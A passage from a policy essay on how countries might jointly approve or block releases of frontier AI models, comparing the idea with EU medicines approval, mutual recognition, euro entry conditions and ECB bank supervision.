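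The EU has therefore shown that 27 countries can give one office sole responsibility for frontier models, but not yet that the office can prevent the release of a dangerous one. The Act doesn't require the office to try. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. An authority that approved releases would need that capacity from the start.

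### How one government switched off two models everywhere

The most abrupt halt to a frontier model so far came from the United States, less than two weeks after the executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. In a directive Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American employees.

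According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, Anthropic could not apply that rule to its customers, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed available. The suspension lasted 18 days.

The case is good evidence that a government can halt a hosted model within hours, without any international agreement. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same directive would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

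It also shows how the wording of an order can change its reach. A company can usually tell roughly where a customer is, so it could comply with a European restriction by refusing connections from Europe, but it usually doesn't know a customer's nationality. So an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American customers, and people in every other country lost access because of a security judgement their own governments had no part in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A common authority would do better to define its orders by information developers already have.

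American export law and the AI Act also differ on what counts as a release. Giving a foreign employee in California access to controlled technology can count as an export under the American rules, but a company that lets its own staff try a model has not, under the AI Act, put it on the market. If a common authority forbade "release" without defining it, an American developer and a French one could interpret the decision differently and deny access to different people.

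### A single approval, as for medicines

Europe already has a system, built over thirty years, in which one approval for a medicine is valid in every member country. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1965 the six members of the European Economic Community agreed that nobody could sell a medicine without official authorisation, and that authorities should judge its quality, safety and efficacy. Each country kept its own authority.

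Next, in 1975, the members harmonised their rules on evidence, covering how to analyse a medicine, test whether it was toxic, run clinical trials and present the results. They also set up a committee of national experts. A company with approval in one country could ask at least five others to accept it, and those countries had 120 days to object.

National authorities nearly always objected. Companies used the procedure only a few dozen times in its first decade, and a simpler version in the 1980s attracted more applications but met the same objections. The committee could give an opinion, but national authorities were free to ignore it. These authorities reviewed the same kinds of tests and still disagreed about how much risk a medicine's benefits could justify. Probably none wanted to be blamed at home for another country's mistake.

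The European Medicines Agency opened in 1995 under a different name. Companies must submit biotechnology medicines to it and, since later reforms, new medicines for cancer, HIV and several other diseases. Assessors from national authorities study the application, a committee with members from every country gives its opinion, and the Commission then issues one approval for the whole EU. The members had shared common tests for twenty years before they began making common decisions. Those tests made common decisions possible, but the members also had to accept that a majority could approve a medicine that some of them would have refused.

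Countries kept control of prices and public funding, and this has not stopped the Agency from working. A model authority could similarly let each country decide whether schools may use an approved model and how much the public sector should pay for it.

Approving a release for every member at once suits a hosted model well, because the authority can watch what happens and reverse its decision. European regulators did this with Acomplia, a weight-loss drug they approved in 2006. By October 2008 they had enough evidence of depression and other psychiatric problems among patients to recommend suspending it, and doctors stopped prescribing it. A hosted model is even easier to withdraw, because users don't have copies of it.

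The Agency's usual timetable would be too slow for AI models, though. Its scientific assessment can take up to 210 days, not counting the time a company needs to answer questions, and developers may release several models a year. The Agency can work faster by assessing evidence as it arrives. It began studying BioNTech and Pfizer's Covid vaccine in October 2020, before the trials had finished, and recommended approval on 21 December, about three weeks after the formal application. A model authority could similarly test versions of a model during training and leave only the final checks until the end, but developers would have to give outsiders access much earlier than most do now.

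Open weights cannot be withdrawn after release the way regulators withdrew Acomplia, so a model authority would have to treat approval of weights as final and ask for stronger evidence before granting it.

### Mutual recognition and its safety exception

The European single market mostly works without central approvals, partly because of a 1979 European Court of Justice ruling on Cassis de Dijon, a blackcurrant liqueur. The liqueur contains 15 to 20 per cent alcohol, but German law required at least 25 per cent for a drink of this kind, so an importer could not sell it in Germany. The German government argued, among other things, that weak liqueurs would get people used to drinking. The court rejected this and held that a label showing the alcohol content would protect buyers well enough. The case led to the general rule that a product lawfully made and sold in one member country can normally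 be sold in the others, even if their rules differ.

A country can still refuse a product for a good enough reason, such as protecting public health or consumers, if no milder measure would work. The treaty separately allows restrictions for public security and for the protection of human life. Countries have more room to refuse when the science is uncertain. In 1983 the Court considered muesli bars with added vitamins, which the Dutch authorities had refused to allow although they were on sale elsewhere in the Community. Since scientists could not say exactly how much of these vitamins was harmful, the Court accepted that each country could choose its own level of protection, as long as it allowed added vitamins that met a real need.

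Applied to hosted models, this would probably give most countries a reason to refuse whenever they wanted one, because scientists know much less about what a new frontier model can do than they know about vitamins. A Dutch approval would be useful for ordinary models, which few governments would bother to refuse, but developers would have to defend a contested frontier model separately in each country. The system would resemble European medicines approval before 1995.

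Under mutual recognition, countries normally trust one another's approvals but keep a safety exception that lets them block a product in an emergency. The exception fails altogether for open weights, because once France has let a developer publish them, Germany cannot keep them out by refusing approval.

The EU did not rely on this route for frontier models. Cassis applies where members have no common rule, and the AI Act supplies one.

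### Certifying countries instead of models

The proposal by Trager and colleagues would leave approvals with national regulators, and an International AI Organization would certify the countries whose laws and regulators met its minimum standards. Countries with leading AI companies may prefer this because foreign inspectors would see less of those companies' trade secrets. The organisation could also monitor firms directly for countries that lack the staff to do it themselves.

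Trade restrictions would make the certificate worth having. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places, and could also refuse to send those places advanced chips. Suppose a country without a certificate licenses a model carelessly, and a carmaker there uses it to write software for its cars. Certified countries would turn away the cars as well as the model. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to adopt these bans in order to be certified. Normally each country would hope that another took on the burden of punishing a careless neighbour. With the bans already in every certified country's law, countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

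Aviation has a similar restriction. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's authority did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the regulator restored Mexico's safety rating in September 2023, which gave Mexico a strong incentive to fix its authority. The AI ban would be harder to enforce, because planes are easy to recognise at an airport but a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which model wrote its code. The ban would depend on declarations from manufacturers, with audits to catch false ones, and the organisation would have to decide how much AI contribution a product needed before the ban applied.

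Certification also checks the regulator rather than each of its decisions, and even a good regulator can make a serious mistake. The American aviation regulator was among the most respected in the world when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on its work. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the EU followed a day later, both before the American regulator acted. Other countries could limit the harm from the mistaken approval because they still had the power to ground the plane themselves.

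They could do the same with a hosted model by ordering the developer to cut off their users, but they could not stop the use of a model once its weights were published. The trade bans would still hurt the country that allowed the release, and fear of them might make its regulator more careful next time, but they would not affect the weights already in circulation. Certification of open weights therefore needs an extra step that lets other members object before publication.

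### What a mistaken approval costs

The number of authorities that can each approve a release matters more when the release cannot be undone. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five regulators wrongly approves 2 per cent of dangerous models and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them approves a given dangerous model is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent.

| Rule for publishing weights | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
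|---|---|---|
| One common authority decides | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of five approvals is enough | 9.6% | Almost none |
| All five must approve | Almost none | 41% |
| Two refusals out of five block publication | Almost none | 8% |

Mutual recognition of open weights, which corresponds to the second row, is nearly five times as likely as a single authority to let a dangerous model through. A developer that knows which regulator is the most lenient might not need to try all five countries. Requiring unanimity prevents this but would refuse two safe models in five. Letting any two members block publication looks best on these numbers.

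Assuming that regulators err independently is too optimistic. If all five regulators use the same test and it misses a way of making a pathogen, all five will miss it, and adding more regulators who use it will not help. Letting some members run their own tests that developers haven't seen would be worthwhile.

These risks are less serious for hosted models because the authority can correct a mistake, which suggests approving a model in two steps. The authority would first allow the developer to host it, watch for problems over several months, and only then consider publication of the weights. Hosting would not reveal every problem, because people who download weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. The authority would have to test such altered versions itself before the second step. Supporters of open models would object that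 the delay hurts researchers and small firms, and for most models they would be right. The delay makes sense only for models near the frontier with capabilities that could cause mass harm.

### What members have to agree on

Every member must use the same definition of release, and it has to cover borderline cases. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it limited the release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The definition must settle whether giving access to a few chosen partners already counts as a release. The American executive order places government access before access for "other trusted partners", which suggests that partner access is the stage to monitor. Under the AI Act, supplying a model commercially to a few customers could also count. Employee access is different, but the summer's incidents showed that a model with internet access,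 used by thousands of employees, can do much of what a released model can. The simplest answer may be to define several stages (internal use, selected partners, public hosting, published weights) and apply each decision to a named stage, so that developers know that permission to host a model does not include permission to publish its weights.

Members also need a common minimum of evidence, which requires the same test conditions as well as the same questions. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably report failure, while one who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Two honest laboratories could therefore report opposite results for the same model. Members would have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and compute available to the model, and whether the tester switches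 off its safeguards. They could then use one another's results, and any country could still add harder tests.

Members will find it hardest to agree on how much risk to accept, and the record of the medicines committees before 1995 suggests that common tests will not produce that agreement. Governments are unlikely to agree on every kind of harm, but for hosted models they don't have to, because each can make the developer change the service locally. China can enforce its content rules this way, and a European country can keep a chatbot away from children. For open weights, the common standard could be limited to a few dangers that no local rule can contain, such as substantial help with weapons capable of mass killing. The Code of Practice would still need to change, because it lets each company set its own limit. Members would have to set a single limit and accept a majority's decision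 to apply it against them.

Members should be able to use emergency powers to suspend a model, but not to release an unapproved one. European medicines law lets a country suspend an approved medicine on its own territory when it must act urgently to protect health. The country must tell the Commission and the European Medicines Agency by the next working day, and the suspension can last until the EU makes a final decision. The same rule would work for hosted models. But medicines law also lets countries allow the temporary use of unapproved medicines in some emergencies. In January 2021 Hungary authorised the Russian vaccine Sputnik V, which the Agency had not approved. The vaccine went to people in Hungary, and other members still did not have to use it. If a government used a similar exception to let its developers publish a model's weights because of a war or a race with another country,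 it would be making that decision for everyone.

Members could therefore keep the right to stop a model before the authority does, but would have to give up the right to release one before the authority approves it. A release of weights has to be stopped before publication, so each member might have the right to call for one delay of, say, 30 days while the authority reviewed its decision. A government could abuse this right to hold up a rival's product. Requiring written reasons, and letting the delay lapse unless other members supported it, would limit the damage to a month.

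## Whether common rules must come before the common authority

A treaty on AI could make countries change their laws before they join a common authority. It could also admit them first and rely on the authority to bring their laws together. European governments argued over the same choice for almost thirty years before they shared a currency. Historians call those who wanted the economies to become similar first "economists", and those who expected common monetary institutions to make them similar "monetarists". (The second name has nothing to do with Milton Friedman's theory of money.)

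### From Werner to Maastricht

In 1970 Pierre Werner, the prime minister of Luxembourg, led a group that planned a monetary union for the six members of the European Community. Mitchell, an economist, writes that the Germans wanted economic policies to converge first, while the Belgians, French and Italians wanted monetary union first. The two sides clashed at the group's first meeting, according to CVCE (2013), a research centre on European integration.

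Suppose prices rise by 6 per cent a year in one country and 2 per cent in another, and the two fix their exchange rate. After five years, the first country's goods have become about 21 per cent more expensive relative to the second's. The economists expected the first country to then devalue or ask its partners for loans. The monetarists expected its government and unions to anticipate the problem and hold down wages, because devaluation would no longer be easy. CVCE adds that this dispute about method hid a disagreement between France and Germany about the kind of union they wanted.

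The Council and Commission of the European Communities published the group's plan, usually called the Werner report, in 1970. It recommended pursuing economic convergence and monetary unification at the same time. Monetary unification had to rest on enough economic convergence, but central banks would start reducing exchange-rate movements between their currencies immediately, as an experiment. By 1980 the Community would have a common system of central banks and a second body, answerable to a European parliament, with power to influence national budgets.

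Governments began with exchange rates, the easier half. The German government had already complained, according to CVCE's *Political reactions in the Member States of the European Communities*, that the Commission's follow-up proposals seemed to favour monetary cooperation over economic harmonisation. Between 1972 and 1976 Britain, Italy and France dropped out of the scheme that linked their currencies, and the oil shock of 1973 pushed national policies further apart. According to a history in Weiler and Kocjan's *Economic and Monetary Union* (2004), coordination shrank in the late 1970s. The economists could blame governments for fixing rates before their economies had converged, but the scheme had no strong common institution behind it, so it was hardly a fair test of the monetarist view.

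The European Monetary System, which began in 1979, gave the monetarists better evidence. Most members kept their currencies within 2.25 per cent of agreed rates, and inflation fell in the weaker economies. A committee under Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, thought the fixed rates had greatly helped to lower it. But inflation also fell in rich countries outside the system, so the fixed rates can't have been the only cause. In September 1992 investors sold the weaker currencies in huge amounts, and Italy and Britain had to leave the exchange-rate mechanism. Only Italy rejoined, in 1996.

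The Delors committee published its own plan, the *Report on economic and monetary union in the European Community*, in 1989 (Committee for the Study of Economic and Monetary Union, 1989). All twelve governors of the members' central banks sat on the committee, which approved the report unanimously (Enderlein and Rubio, *25 Years After the Delors Report*, 2014). The committee repeated Werner's call for parallel progress but admitted that perfect parallelism was impossible. Some members wanted central banks to pool about a tenth of their reserves early on, in a fund that would serve as a "training ground" for joint decisions, but the committee as a whole did not adopt this idea. It also advised against explicit deadlines, because nobody could say in advance when countries would be ready for each stage. Comparing the two plans, the economist Maes points out that Werner wanted a strong economic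 body beside the monetary one, whereas the Delors report concentrated on the monetary side.

The Maastricht Treaty gave the economists entry conditions and gave the monetarists a date, against the committee's advice. Under Article 109j, reproduced in CVCE's *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria* (2012), the final stage would begin on 1 January 1999 if governments had not chosen another date by the end of 1997. Countries that qualified would go ahead, and the rest could follow later. The default date mattered because too few countries qualified for an earlier start when the leaders met in December 1996.

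### How governments applied the criteria in 1998

The treaty set four convergence criteria, one of which covered both deficits and debt. The limits in the table come from the treaty and the National Bank of Belgium's *The Maastricht convergence criteria*. The other figures come from the *Opinion of the Central Bank Council concerning convergence in the European Union* (1998) by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

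| Condition | Limit | The eleven countries that joined in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.5 percentage points above the three best performers, which came to 2.7 per cent | 1.1 to 1.8 per cent |
| Government deficit | 3 per cent of GDP | All within the limit, with France exactly on it |
| Public debt | 60 per cent of GDP, unless the ratio was falling towards it fast enough | Three below the limit, eight above |
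| Exchange rate | Two years in the European exchange-rate mechanism without devaluing | Nine met it; Italy and Finland had joined too recently |
| Long-term interest rates | 2 percentage points above the countries with the lowest inflation, which came to 7.8 per cent | 5.5 to 6.7 per cent |

The conditions had a large effect before any country joined. The European Commission calculated that the average deficit in the Community fell from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 1993 to 2.4 per cent in 1997. Italy cut its deficit from 6.7 per cent to 2.7 per cent in one year, according to European Sources Online. Some of the improvement was temporary. Italy raised a special tax for Europe and later refunded part of it, while France counted a one-off payment from France Télécom for the company's future pensions. The Bundesbank had warned against measures whose effects would reverse after entry.

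Debt was harder to disguise. Belgium's was 129.4 per cent of GDP in 1991, according to a forecast in Hansard (1992), the record of the British parliament. By 1997 it had fallen to 122.2 per cent, and at that pace Belgium would have needed about fifty more years to reach 60 per cent. Italy's debt rose from 101.2 to 121.6 per cent over the same period and had only just started to fall by the end of it. Governments admitted both countries anyway by deciding that neither had an "excessive deficit". The final decision, in CVCE's *Decision of the Brussels European Council on the Member States* (2013), does not mention a debt figure for any country.

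Governments had little political choice but to admit Belgium and Italy to the euro. Belgium had a monetary union with Luxembourg, which easily qualified, and Italy was a founding member of the Community. The Independent's *They're in* judged at the time that neither country could have been kept out until 2030 or beyond. The German government and the Bundesbank asked for firmer promises on debt instead. Governments also let Italy and Finland past the two-year exchange-rate rule because they thought the two currencies had been stable enough. Sweden failed the same rule and stayed out, though its government did not want to join anyway. All this was legal because the treaty's protocol says only that the criteria "shall guide" the decision.

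Governments had less freedom over a few laws. Each country had to make its central bank independent, and the treaty forbade central banks to lend to governments. Sweden's central-bank law did not comply, which was a second reason for excluding it. But each country kept control of its taxes, pensions and most of its public spending. Members therefore needed a few matching laws, plus limits on results that each country could meet in its own way.

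### What economic theory said about entry

Maastricht's conditions had little to do with what theorists thought a currency union required. The theory of optimum currency areas, which deals with when regions gain by sharing a currency, began with Robert Mundell in 1961. If buyers switch from timber to cars, the region that makes timber gets unemployment and the region that makes cars gets rising prices. If the timber region has its own currency, that currency can fall and make its timber cheaper abroad, but under a shared currency either its wages have to fall or its workers have to move to the car region.

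Ronald McKinnon added in 1963 that a very open economy loses less by giving up its currency. When such an economy devalues, so many prices rise that workers soon demand higher wages, which cancels the benefit. Peter Kenen argued in 1969 that a country with many industries can withstand trouble in one of them, and that a shared budget can send money to a region in difficulty.

Europe was a poor candidate by most of these tests. Few people moved between countries for work, and the Community's budget was little more than 1 per cent of its output. The Delors committee knew this and warned that regions at the edge of Europe might lose industry to the centre. It called for flexible wages and mobile workers, but neither became a condition of entry.

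In *The Endogeneity of the Optimum Currency Area Criteria* (1998), Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose argued that a country could fail the tests for joining a currency union beforehand and pass them because it had joined. They expected a shared currency to increase trade, and trade to make booms and slumps coincide, so that one interest rate would suit every member. They used thirty years of data on twenty industrial countries to compare how much each pair traded with how closely their economies moved together. Because countries often tie their currencies to those of their main trading partners, which could itself align their economies, Frankel and Rose used only the part of trade predicted by distance, common borders and common languages. An increase in trade of one standard deviation from the average raised the correlation between two economies from about 0.22 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

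Paul Krugman had argued the opposite in 1993, because industries cluster when trade is easy. About two-thirds of American car production was in the Midwest, while no European country had even 40 per cent of Europe's. If integration made Europe more like the United States, a slump in one industry would hit one country hard and spare the others. Frankel and Rose accepted that this could happen, but in their data the other effects of trade outweighed it.

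Later researchers mostly found an effect in the same direction as Frankel and Rose's, but smaller. Inklaar, Jong-A-Pin and de Haan (2008) allowed for specialisation, financial links and similar economic policies, and found that trade had a much smaller effect on the correlation of business cycles than earlier work had. The claim that a common currency greatly increases trade has also weakened. Rose estimated in 2000 that countries with a common currency trade over three times as much, but his sample of currency unions consisted largely of small or poor countries. For the euro, Glick and Rose (2016) put the gain at about 50 per cent, while Larch and colleagues (2019) could not distinguish it from zero. On Frankel and Rose's own estimates, the correlation rises by roughly 0.1 for each unit of the natural logarithm of trade. Even 50 per cent more trade would therefore add only about 0.1 × ln(1.5)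 ≈ 0.04, far too little to make an unsuitable member suitable.

### What the euro crisis settled

In its first decade, the euro made some members less alike. The European Central Bank set one interest rate, which was low for Ireland and Spain, where prices were rising faster than average. Both had large housing booms. Lenders charged Greece barely more than Germany. Between 1999 and 2008, labour costs per unit of output rose by about a quarter or more in Greece, Ireland and Spain, and hardly at all in Germany.

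The Maastricht entry conditions would not have caught the danger in Ireland or Spain. In 2007 both governments had budget surpluses, and public debt was only about 24 per cent of GDP in Ireland and 36 per cent in Spain. The dangerous debts were in banks and among property developers, and the conditions did not measure those. Belgium, which had the highest debt ratio in 1998, never needed a rescue.

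Greece could no longer borrow affordably in 2010, after the revisions to its deficit figures, and other governments had to lend to it. Ireland needed a rescue later that year, Portugal in 2011, and Spain's banks in 2012. The Delors committee had warned in 1989 that markets might restrain governments too slowly or too suddenly, and both happened. Unemployment passed 25 per cent in Greece and Spain.

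The original treaty had provided no rescue fund and barred members from taking over one another's debts. Governments created a temporary fund in 2010 and a permanent one, able to lend €500 billion, in 2012. They tightened the budget rules and agreed to give the European Central Bank supervision of the largest banks. The bank's president probably calmed lenders most with his promise in July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then produced a plan to buy the bonds of countries in trouble, but never had to use it.

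Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier named this pattern in *Failing Forward?* (2016). Governments with different interests agree on the least that all of them can accept, so they create incomplete institutions. When these institutions fail in a crisis, governments add just enough to survive it. The additions are also incomplete and lead to another crisis. Jones and colleagues warn that repeated rescues can reduce public support for integration.

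This describes the euro well, but crises do not always lead members to integrate further. In the 1970s they drove countries out of the linked exchange rates, and in 1992 they drove Britain out for good. The difference in 2010 was probably how damaging it would have been to leave. A Greek government that abandoned the euro would have faced a run on its banks and debts in a currency it could no longer issue. On this evidence, the monetarists were right that membership would eventually produce common institutions, provided members could not easily leave. They were too optimistic that it would make the economies similar.

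### West Africa's postponed currency

Several West African countries chose the economists' order, requiring members to meet common conditions before they shared a currency. In 2000 Ghana, Nigeria and three of their neighbours planned to launch one in 2003. The conditions included low inflation, small deficits, limited central-bank lending to governments, and enough foreign reserves to pay for several months of imports. Too few countries met them, and leaders moved the launch to 2005, then 2009, then 2015. The Economic Community of West African States, a larger bloc, next planned a currency called the eco for 2020. In 2019 the press reported that only Togo met all the main conditions. In 2021 the bloc's leaders set a new date of 2027.

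Countries often met a condition one year and missed it the next, when oil prices fell or an epidemic struck. Small countries also could not be sure their efforts would lead to a union, because it depended on Nigeria, which produced about two-thirds of the bloc's output. The Maastricht Treaty avoided this problem by setting a date on which qualified countries could start without the others, although it helped that both France and Germany qualified.

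Togo already shared a currency, the CFA franc, and a central bank with seven other countries, including Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. Both date from French colonial rule. Many of these countries also miss the region's conditions, but their inflation has usually been well below Ghana's or Nigeria's. A common institution can evidently work without much prior convergence. This one has had help, however, because the CFA franc is fixed to the euro and France guarantees that the central bank can exchange it.

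### Draft entry conditions for an AI authority

This history applies to AI only by analogy. Its main lesson is that entry conditions should measure what the authority will depend on. The debt limit did this badly for Ireland and Spain. The conditions should also be hard to meet for a single year and then abandon. The four conditions below are a first draft, and their figures are guesses that negotiators would have to test.

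| Condition | How to test it | When a country must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can enter data centres | The law gives them access to chips and training logs within 48 hours, and they get it on two unannounced visits in the past year | Before joining |
| The country knows where its advanced chips are | Auditors compare manufacturers' sales records with declared sites and estimate that no more than 5,000 chips are missing | Within two years of joining |
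| The country can stop publication of weights | The law bans publication of covered models without approval, and in a drill a binding order reaches a developer within 24 hours | Before joining |
| The regulator is independent and competent | Its head has a fixed term, ministers cannot overrule its findings, and its staff reproduce the authority's results on a sample of model tests | Independence before joining, competence within three years |

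Visits and drills matter because officials can ignore a law that exists on paper, as happened with Greece's accounting rules. The limit on missing chips is a fixed number rather than a percentage because 5 per cent of a million chips is 50,000, which could be enough for a very large training run. Five thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit is still generous, since the same chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months, and a stricter authority would set a lower one.

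The conditions don't cover laws on bias, copyright or the use of AI in schools. They also don't require the same kind of regulator everywhere. A new agency could meet them, and so could an office inside an existing ministry if the minister could not give it orders. This follows how Europe treated central banks, which had to be independent but did not have to be organised identically.

### Whether membership would create the conditions

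Countries would probably gain the necessary skills through membership. Inspectors can learn by visiting sites with experienced colleagues from other countries, and a small regulator can borrow the authority's testers while it trains its own. Chip records should improve as well, because one member's record of a sale can expose a gap in another's register. A country that had to show these skills and records before joining might never reach the standard alone. For skills, the monetarist order, in which the common authority comes first, therefore looks better. This conclusion does not depend on Frankel and Rose's disputed link between currencies and trade.

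Countries are less likely to pass the common laws after joining an authority than before. A government can tell its parliament that an unpopular law is the price of entry, but it can't use that argument once the country has joined. Italy cut its deficit by four percentage points of GDP in the year that decided its admission to the euro. After joining, it took about a decade to bring its debt down to 104 per cent of GDP. An AI authority would probably have the most influence over a country's laws just before the country joined.

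Krugman's objection has a counterpart in AI. Under common rules, companies could put data centres wherever electricity was cheapest and keep their researchers elsewhere. After ten years, one member might depend on hosting chips and another on selling models, while a third only bought services from both. They might then disagree more about a compute cap than when they joined. Entry conditions can't prevent this, so the authority would need a voting rule that still produced decisions when members' interests diverged.

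Membership can also hide differences between countries. Lenders stopped distinguishing between Greece and Germany once both used the euro. Customers might likewise stop asking how well a country's inspectors work once the authority has approved that country, and a weak regulator would then lose a reason to improve. The authority should therefore repeat the visits and drills after a country joins, and publish each country's results separately.

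Negotiators will also want exceptions. The debt rule had one for countries whose debt was falling fast enough, and governments stretched it for members they could not refuse. A country with many chips or a leading AI company would be just as hard to refuse. An exception for a missing chip register might be reasonable if the country had a plan and a deadline for creating one, but any exception to the ban on unapproved weights would defeat the ban for every member.

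### Whether an AI authority can afford to learn from crises

One tempting plan for AI, based on the euro's history, is to start with incomplete rules and add the rest in response to crises. The European Commission's formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 break-ins by AI agents are an early example of such a response. The plan could work for hosted models, because the authority can write a better rule before the next release.

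The plan is much worse for open weights, because no one can recall a released model that helps people make a pathogen. In the euro crisis, Greece's partners could lend it money after the damage had begun, and a bank supervisor that started work in 2014 could still make banks safer. A crisis might also fail to strengthen the authority, because a member could respond to an AI-assisted attack by leaving and building whatever it thought it needed for defence. Leaving would probably harm it less than leaving the euro would have harmed Greece.

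Waiting for common rules is also dangerous. Suppose an authority that starts early goes through three crises before its rules are adequate, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm. The chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If countries instead spend ten years making their laws similar, and the risk without an authority is 2 per cent a year, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and a small change would reverse the order. But countries waiting for an AI authority would face the danger without one, whereas a West African country waiting for the eco, the planned common currency, could keep using its existing currency.

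A treaty could reduce both risks by giving the authority its powers in stages. The authority would open on a fixed date, and its first members would be all the countries that had passed the required laws on inspection, independence and weights. From the first day, it would count compute and test models, and could order a hosted model to be suspended. It would not approve publishing the weights of the most dangerous class of models until its members had met the conditions on chip records and competence. Until then, publishing those weights would stay illegal in every member country.

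Developers of open models could fairly object that slow governments might extend the ban indefinitely. The treaty could partly address this by letting the authority consider applications from countries that had met all the conditions, even if others were late, as Maastricht let qualified countries start without the rest. Some governments with strong open-weight developers would still refuse to join. Even if the authority allows other exceptions, it must not exempt these governments' companies to persuade them to join.

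## Supervising companies under national laws that still differ

An authority that opens before its members' laws match has to supervise companies under different national rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) has done this since November 2014, when it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. It has removed some of the differences itself and adapted to others, but a few left it powerless when a bank failed.

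### How the Single Supervisory Mechanism works

The Single Supervisory Mechanism consists of the ECB and the bank supervisors of the participating countries. Its founding law is Regulation 1024/2013, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library. The ECB is responsible for the whole system but directly supervises only significant banks. A bank normally counts as significant if it meets any of these conditions:

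- its assets exceed €30 billion
- its assets exceed 20 per cent of its country's GDP and are at least €5 billion
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country
- it has requested or received direct help from the euro area's rescue funds
- the ECB decides that it matters to the national economy or does a great deal of business across borders.

Because of the top-three rule, the ECB supervises some banks in even the smallest member countries. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) gives a total of 112 significant banks from January 2026. National authorities supervise nearly 2,000 smaller banks under the ECB's general instructions, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of these banks if it thinks this is necessary to maintain high standards.

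A joint team supervises each significant bank day to day. CMS's *ECB is now one of the leading global bank regulators* describes these teams as ECB staff with help from national staff. The leader works for the ECB and usually comes from a different country than the bank. If a team thinks a Portuguese bank needs more capital, it drafts a decision and sends it to the Supervisory Board, where every national authority has a seat. If the board agrees, the decision stands unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within ten working days. The Portuguese members of the team can read the loan files and know the local courts, while their foreign leader has less reason to protect a Portuguese bank.

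The team also has to know Portuguese law. EU regulations apply directly in every member country, but important parts of European banking law are in directives, which set a result and leave each country to write its own law to achieve it. Article 4(3) of Regulation 1024/2013 therefore requires the ECB to apply the national laws that implement these directives, as well as those through which countries choose among options in EU regulations. No EU institution had been asked to apply national law in this way before.

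The case of Banca Carige, a troubled bank in Genoa, shows how hard it can be to supervise companies under differing national laws. The ECB put the bank under temporary administrators in January 2019. An EU directive had given supervisors powers to remove a bank's managers and to appoint temporary administrators, but Italy had put the two powers into separate provisions with different conditions. A small shareholder sued, and in 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the ECB's decision. The court reasoned that the Italian provision the ECB had used did not allow it to replace the bank's governing bodies on the ground of a particularly significant deterioration in the bank's situation, according to Lefebvre Giuffrè's *Economic and monetary policy*. Nor could the ECB rely on the directive's wording if Italian law clearly contradicted it, according to A&O Shearman's *EU General Court clarifies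 position on right to bring legal proceedings* (2022).

In July 2025 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, rejected the argument about the Italian legal basis, and sent the case back to the lower court (Bion, *EU Court of Justice refers a case concerning ECB's takeover*). By then, more than six years had passed since the ECB acted, and another bank had absorbed Carige. In a different case, the ECB opposed Silvio Berlusconi's large holding in Banca Mediolanum but lost because he had acquired the holding before Italy put the relevant EU rules into its own law (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

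### The options that the ECB could make uniform

Countries also differed because EU law allowed it. Danièle Nouy, who chaired the Supervisory Board, wrote in the ECB's report on its supervisory work in 2015 that more than 160 provisions, known as national options and discretions, left some choice to national governments or supervisors. The interviewer in the ECB's *Interview with Börsen-Zeitung* (2015) put the number at 155. Nouy accepted that some of these provisions reflected real national conditions, but she blamed many others on unquestioned tradition, national interest, or banks' influence over their regulators.

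These choices could change a bank's reported health. A bank that has lost money may owe less tax in future, for example. Some banks could count that expected saving as capital, and countries were phasing out this practice at different speeds, so two banks with the same loans and losses could report different amounts of capital. Before it started supervising, the ECB examined 130 banks and applied one definition of a bad loan to all of them. Their total bad loans rose by about €136 billion, partly because of the common definition and partly because inspectors looked more closely.

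The ECB found that about 120 of the options were for the supervisor to decide. As the new supervisor, it could make each choice once for every significant bank, without any parliament changing the law. It followed the global standard where one existed and otherwise took the most cautious option. It published its choices in a regulation and a guide in March 2016. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank regulation harmonizes options* reports that the regulation covers banks' own funds, capital requirements, liquidity and large exposures, and took effect on 1 October 2016.

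EU law normally counted a borrower as in default after 90 days without payment, but supervisors could allow 180 days for some loans secured on property. A mortgage 120 days overdue could therefore be in default in one country and not in another. One article of *Regulation (EU) 2016/445 of the European Central Bank* (2016) set the limit at 90 days for all the banks the ECB supervised directly.

The ECB extended most of these choices to smaller banks in 2017, through a guideline that national supervisors had to follow from January 2018. Some exceptions made sense for small banks, such as letting them combine their risk and audit committees. But the ECB could not change options already exercised in national legislation, according to its *Harmonising options and discretions within the euro area* (2017). By Nouy's figures, there were at least 40 of these, and only lawmakers could remove them.

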